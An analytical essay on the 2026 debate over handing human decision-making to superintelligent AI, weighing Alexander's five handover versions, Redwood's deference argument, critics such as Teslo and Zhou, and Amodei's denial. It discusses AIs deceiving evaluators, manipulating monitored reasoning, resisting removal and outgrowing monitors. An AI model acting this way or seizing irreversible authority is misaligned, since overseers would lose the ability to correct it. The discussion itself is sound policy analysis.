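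Ball wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities and become "a new kind of man, not a transhuman, but a man expanded". This is closer to Vinge's teams of humans and computers than to Bostrom's posthumans. The vision is attractive, but it describes individuals, while the consensus he rejects is mostly about institutions. A lawyer who uses AI to handle ten times as many cases may still have no more say in who writes the laws.

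Ball sees this gap, and told his audience that the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asked how to restructure free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. He opened that post with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison's solution was to give each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others. That works when the branches are roughly equal in power, which they might not be if one were a superintelligence.

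### Alexander's five versions

The same month, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered a qualified defence of handover in his essay *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander thinks critics confuse handover with successionism. In a handover, humans still put their own interests first but conclude that aligned AI in positions of control would serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

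He presents five versions, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names refer to familiar political arrangements and, taken literally, imply very different handovers.

| Version | Who decides | What humans keep | Whether people could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Humans, until they threaten the basic order | Elections and ordinary politics | Perhaps, though the AI could block the attempt |
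| President Claude | An AI in the highest executive office | A constitution, a legislature and courts | Yes, while officials and soldiers obey the law |
| Parliament of Angels | A group of AIs that debate and vote | Any say they have in choosing the members | Only if humans can dissolve it |
| Night Watchman | An AI on security, humans on the rest | Most of ordinary life and politics | Probably not |
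| God | The AI, on everything | Whatever the AI leaves them | Only if the AI agrees |

Kemalism takes its name from Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of his secular state. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and both times let civilians govern again within a few years. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave people alone as long as they respected certain limits. But the guardian decides when someone has crossed those limits, and after the 1960 coup the military regime hanged the prime minister. Turkish civilians eventually curbed the army, which was easier than curbing an AI would be because the army consisted of other Turks.

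President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, would hold the most powerful job in a system that could still dismiss it. Whether this counts as a handover depends on whether the dismissal would work. A parliament of AIs might be safer than a president because its members could correct one another. If five AIs are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. But if all five are copies of one model, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 90 percent of the time.

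In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI with only that job would leave people a great deal of freedom, but it might be harder to remove than President Claude, because if people could switch it off, so could an attacker who had seized their controls. The amount of control people give an AI therefore doesn't determine whether they can take it back, and even a small handover can be permanent.

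In the last version, people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026) quotes this passage in *Handing over humanity* and thinks, without being certain, that this is the version Alexander favours. The argument depends almost entirely on people knowing that the AI is aligned. If they really knew it was wise and good, letting it choose would be much less frightening, but the argument gives them no way to find out.

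Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent people in AI safety, the most concrete account of handover. Concrete accounts are needed because "handover" can mean either a guardian that hardly ever intervenes or a ruler that nobody can remove, and someone who supports the first may dread the second.

### The case for handing over

Supporters of handing control to AI expect it to make better decisions than people do. In their view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They often argue, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and perhaps not at all.

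An essay from the research group Forethought extends this argument to ethics. It recommends handing control to AIs that reflect philosophically, because they are more likely than people or unreflective AIs to answer important moral questions correctly and avoid horrendous moral errors. People made such an error with slavery, which most societies in history permitted and many of their best thinkers defended.

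The essay also replies to the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise humans, arguing that far more beings may end up seriously disenfranchised without one, because people may create digital minds and give them no rights. One of the handoff proposals it finds most promising is to give AIs basic political rights. This is a bigger change than it sounds, because software can multiply. If a million AIs had the vote and their number doubled every year, they would equal the present human population after thirteen years. The essay's count of the disenfranchised also includes digital minds that people could choose not to create. A society that doubts it would treat them fairly has good reason not to make billions of them.

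Handing control to an AI might also end dangerous rivalry. Two countries in a race would both do better if both held back, but each fears that the other will cheat. If they gave an AI the power to stop either of them from racing, neither could gain by cheating. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in 1651, that people should submit to an absolute sovereign to escape a war of everyone against everyone. John Locke replied that this was like avoiding polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions, because an absolute ruler could do people more harm than they could do one another.

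Locke's reply is a good argument against an absolute ruler, but stopping a race would take only an AI that enforced one treaty. The harder problem is who would build it, because each country would want to train the enforcer or at least inspect it thoroughly. Two countries that trusted each other enough to agree on an enforcer might not need one.

The third argument is that no alternative to handing over control is stable. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI improves, anyone who refuses to defer to it on more and more decisions will fall behind, and that people can't control AI beyond some level of capability. The post therefore considers deferring to AI one of the main strategies for managing AI risk. Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions.

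A person can dislike handover and still expect competition to bring it about, as Ball said of the silent consensus. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds it easy to oppose handover in principle. But roon thinks that betting on AI has been the best predictor of any organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever they originally wanted.

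Redwood's advice on timing is the opposite of Alexander's fifth version. If people must defer to AI, Redwood recommends choosing one only slightly more capable than automating safety research and strategy requires. That makes sense because a weaker AI is easier to check and less able to deceive, while Alexander's version asks people to judge a godlike AI, the hardest kind to judge. But an early handover could still leave people relying on AI they can't judge. If AIs of modest ability build all the later ones and decide the strategy, nobody may be left who knows enough to take the work back.

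### Teslo, Zhou and the case against

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay on November 11. It opens with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option and it was much better than everyone dying. She was struck by how casually he said it. She asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

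Self-driving cars show how much testing a claim of safety can require. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. Nobody can test an AI that rules the world this way, because there is only one world and humanity might not recover from the first failure.

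Examining an AI before giving it power may not expose hostility, because a hostile AI has a strong reason to behave well in the exam. Suppose people put the chance that an AI is benevolent at 80 percent, and a benevolent AI would always pass. If nine out of ten hostile AIs would fail, a pass raises that chance to about 98 percent. If only one in ten would fail, because the others can work out which behavior passes, a pass raises it to about 82 percent. Exams therefore reveal least about the AIs that are best at deception. OpenAI's chief scientist has reported that models are getting better at manipulating the reasoning that his company reads to check on them.

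A permanent ruler would also have to stay good. If each generation of AI had a 99.9 percent chance of passing on its values intact, those values would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand generations. AI might become much better than that at preserving its values, and human governments go wrong far more often. But people have survived bad governments mostly because they could eventually get rid of them.

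Jack Despain Zhou is the bluntest of the critics on consent. He had mostly stayed out of arguments about AI, but his daughter was about to be born and he decided he could not just watch. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), he writes that he wants it on record: "I do not consent." One man's refusal can't settle what everyone should do, but it raises the question of who could consent for everyone. A referendum could give a government the consent of a majority. It is much harder to see how that majority could consent for everyone else, including people not yet born, to something that none of them could ever reverse.

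Zhou's deeper objection is that there is no single human will for an AI to serve. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so perfect alignment is impossible, and "a permanent peace means permanent losers". A puzzle from voting theory supports him. Suppose a third of people rank three plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. However wise or kind the AI is, two-thirds of people will prefer one of the other plans to its choice. If it picks A, two-thirds would rather have C. If it picks B, two-thirds would rather have A, and if it picks C, two-thirds would rather have B.

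Elections have the same flaw, but the losers can try again. A good AI ruler might do better than Zhou expects by finding compromises or letting groups live separately under different plans. His argument also applies to every human government, yet nobody concludes that all governments are equally bad. The argument is strong against permanent rule but weaker against an AI that people can overrule.

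But if the ruler were reliably good, life might resemble that in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines called Minds run a rich and pleasant civilisation. Parekh notes that Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future, and that Elon Musk calls it the best picture of a future with AI. Musk has also said that humans will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives. Plenty of people would accept such a life, and someone living under a cruel government today might do so at once.

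In 1861, John Stuart Mill discussed a similar idea, that a perfectly good despot would provide the best government. He thought it a serious mistake, because people who never take part in decisions lose the habit of thinking about them. A supporter of handover can reply that most people hardly take part in decisions now, since one vote among a hundred million almost never changes a result. But voters can still remove a government together, and politicians behave differently because they know it. Even a unanimous public could not remove a permanent ruler and could only make requests.

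### Tasks, rules and permanent authority

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three kinds of delegation: letting an AI complete a task, letting it make decisions within rules people can change, and giving it authority people cannot take back.

| Area | Completing a task | Deciding within rules | Authority people cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Drives a passenger to an address | Sets routes and speed limits for a city, which the council can overrule | Runs all transport after nobody else is able to |
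| Drug design | Designs a molecule for doctors to test | Chooses which trials receive public money, under a mandate from parliament | Decides who gets treatment, with no appeal |
| Government | Drafts a bill | Sets welfare payments under a law that courts can enforce | Makes the laws, including those on its own powers |

The evidence for self-driving cars is about how well they drive. The insurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo reported in 2024 that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had produced 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers would have. That is a good reason to let the cars drive. People agree on what a crash is, and a city can count crashes. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival company, after one of its driverless cars dragged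 a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

An AI-designed drug still goes through trials, and a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it. An AI that chose which diseases to work on would have more influence than one that designed the molecules, because it would have to weigh, say, a rare illness in children against a common one in old age. It could not find the right answer by experiment, though a parliament could give it a mandate and later revise that mandate.

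Governing consists mostly of that kind of weighing. If an AI halved crime by watching everyone all the time, some people would call this a triumph and others a police state, and the crime figures would not show who was right. A good record in traffic or chemistry is therefore weak evidence that an AI should govern, because much of governing is deciding what counts as a good record.

The middle kind of delegation is compatible with self-government. Most rich democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, and their citizens are still generally considered self-governing because a legislature can change the bank's mandate. But a legal right to overrule the AI is worth little if people depend on the AI too much to use that right, as with the hospital that stopped training its doctors.

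Some tasks also have consequences that nobody can reverse. An autonomous weapon that picks its own targets can start a war just by completing its task, and an AI that builds its successor might settle who holds authority for a very long time.

### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Mills called this a debate about "free will", which is a little misleading because the dispute is about who governs, not whether people can make choices at all.

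Anthropic's rivals had already spoken out against handing control to AI. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* covered Sam Altman's remarks to that effect in early November. Castro reports that Altman later called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI head, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither man named Anthropic in these remarks.

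Mills collected several of Amodei's earlier remarks, which look different once the kinds of delegation are separated.

- In February 2026 he told *The New York Times* that people will really want to give AI control where lives and safety are at stake. This could mean tasks, such as driving or diagnosis, or decisions within rules.
- The same month he told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. That is a task, though an exceptionally dangerous one.
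- In November 2024 he said that AI systems might lead research groups and order humans around. This is real authority over people, but a university could end it.
- In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", with their judgment perhaps deriving from human values.

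The last remark comes closest to handover, since whoever distributes the resources has much of the power of a government. Amodei offered it as a possibility, not a plan. He has also said that people will often want to keep control even when AI would make better decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also said he would not trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for security.

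The comparison works well against the argument from better decisions, because someone can accept that the AI might decide better and still reject its rule. It is less effective against the argument that nothing else is stable. Democracy is a workable alternative to autocracy, but Redwood claims that people may have no workable way to stay in charge once AI is capable enough, and preferring self-government does not create one.

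Amodei also distinguished governing from completing a task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. But he has a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He would consider limits on letting AI build its successors too autonomously, and thinks some uses may have to slow down or stop so that people can adjust to losing jobs. His distinction is useful but leaves out the cases in between. An AI that sets welfare payments under a law does more than complete a task and less than govern a country, and most of the difficult choices in the next few years will probably involve such cases.

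Amodei then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans such as "human control" without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. The complaint is fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also automating as much work as they can. But Amodei also had commercial reasons to speak up. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, and some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing control to AI was feeding a political backlash. That same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

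Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. On December 5, Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". A 2023 slide made public in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

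Mowshowitz reached the opposite conclusion about Amodei. He thinks the denial matches what Amodei has always said in public, and he doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval or counts as a statement by Amodei. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, has also disavowed the silent consensus. On this evidence, Amodei probably opposes rule by AI, and some of his colleagues probably expect it. Williams's doubts would be easier to answer if Amodei said which decisions he would never let an AI make, and how his company would keep competition from forcing it to hand those decisions over.

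There are only estimates of how common the view is. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Ball told Axios that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. Williams describes it as mainstream among effective altruists, many of whom are in AI safety, and extremely unpopular with the public.

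These are the impressions of three people who know the field, all of whom dislike the idea and so might be quicker to notice it. "Some version" is also broad enough that the man in Teslo's opening story would count as a handoverist, although he didn't want a handover. A poll that separated people who hope for a handover from those who only expect one would be more informative, because the second group might support an alternative if someone offered one.

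### Whether the opponents have another plan

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes handover but thinks most of his allies have not faced the problem. He argues that every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would soon collapse. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. A week of denials did not change his view that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." He writes that AI companies know people do not want a handover, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope that somebody, perhaps the AI, will work out the details.

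His challenge applies even if alignment succeeds. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its controllers want. If the company keeps control, a few executives may rule the world. If a government takes control, a few officials may rule it instead. If everyone gets an equally powerful AI, someone may use theirs to make a plague. Compared with these outcomes, letting a well-meaning AI decide can start to look like the moderate choice.

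OpenAI answered on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that building smarter AI is imperative. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Mowshowitz called the post excellent, but Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

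Downes has a point, because the limits are supposed to be "evolving", and a limit that rises whenever a company is ready to pass it does not restrain anyone. The proposal also refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can show how fast models are improving, but it is a poor measure of how far they are ahead of people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that measure AI passed humans years ago, when no one had lost control of it.

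Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two AIs in charge. This would spread power widely, which Zhou and Buterin would both welcome. But Mowshowitz's worry about stability applies here. A small lead could widen, as Buterin fears, until the billions of AIs serve whoever owns the strongest one.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, has the most developed answer. As Mowshowitz describes it, Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and so keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present course this will fail and people will quickly lose control.

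An invented example shows why the pace matters. Suppose today's monitoring could cope with AI twice as capable as today's, and researchers improve it by 20 percent a year while AI improves by 50 percent. AI would outgrow the monitoring in about three years. If a cap held AI's improvement to 20 percent a year, AI would never outgrow it. Barak's plan needs such a cap, and Mowshowitz notes that he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

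The plan also depends on knowing which systems are aligned, so it has the same problem as the exam. If people can still switch the monitors off, they have delegated a decision within rules, but if they can't, the monitors are something like Alexander's Night Watchman, and a plan meant to avoid a handover involves a small one.

Mowshowitz is right that none of these answers is complete, but the halt he proposes is incomplete too. It would have to withstand the same competition that he thinks would undermine the alternatives, and it needs inspectors and treaties that do not yet exist. One advantage of a halt is that if it fails, people face roughly the choice they face now, possibly with more knowledge, whereas a permanent handover that goes wrong leaves them no further choices.

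Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warns that AI companies may hand their own work over to AI. It wants governments to find out quickly how far this has gone by requiring companies to report how much of the process is automated. This information would be useful whichever plan people choose, but the figures would need careful interpretation. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase in September, for example, but that doesn't show who made the decisions. It would be more revealing to know how often people reject or change what the AI proposes, and whether they could still do the work without it. If they almost never changed or rejected its proposals and could barely do the work themselves, a handover would have happened inside the company, whatever its chief executive had said.
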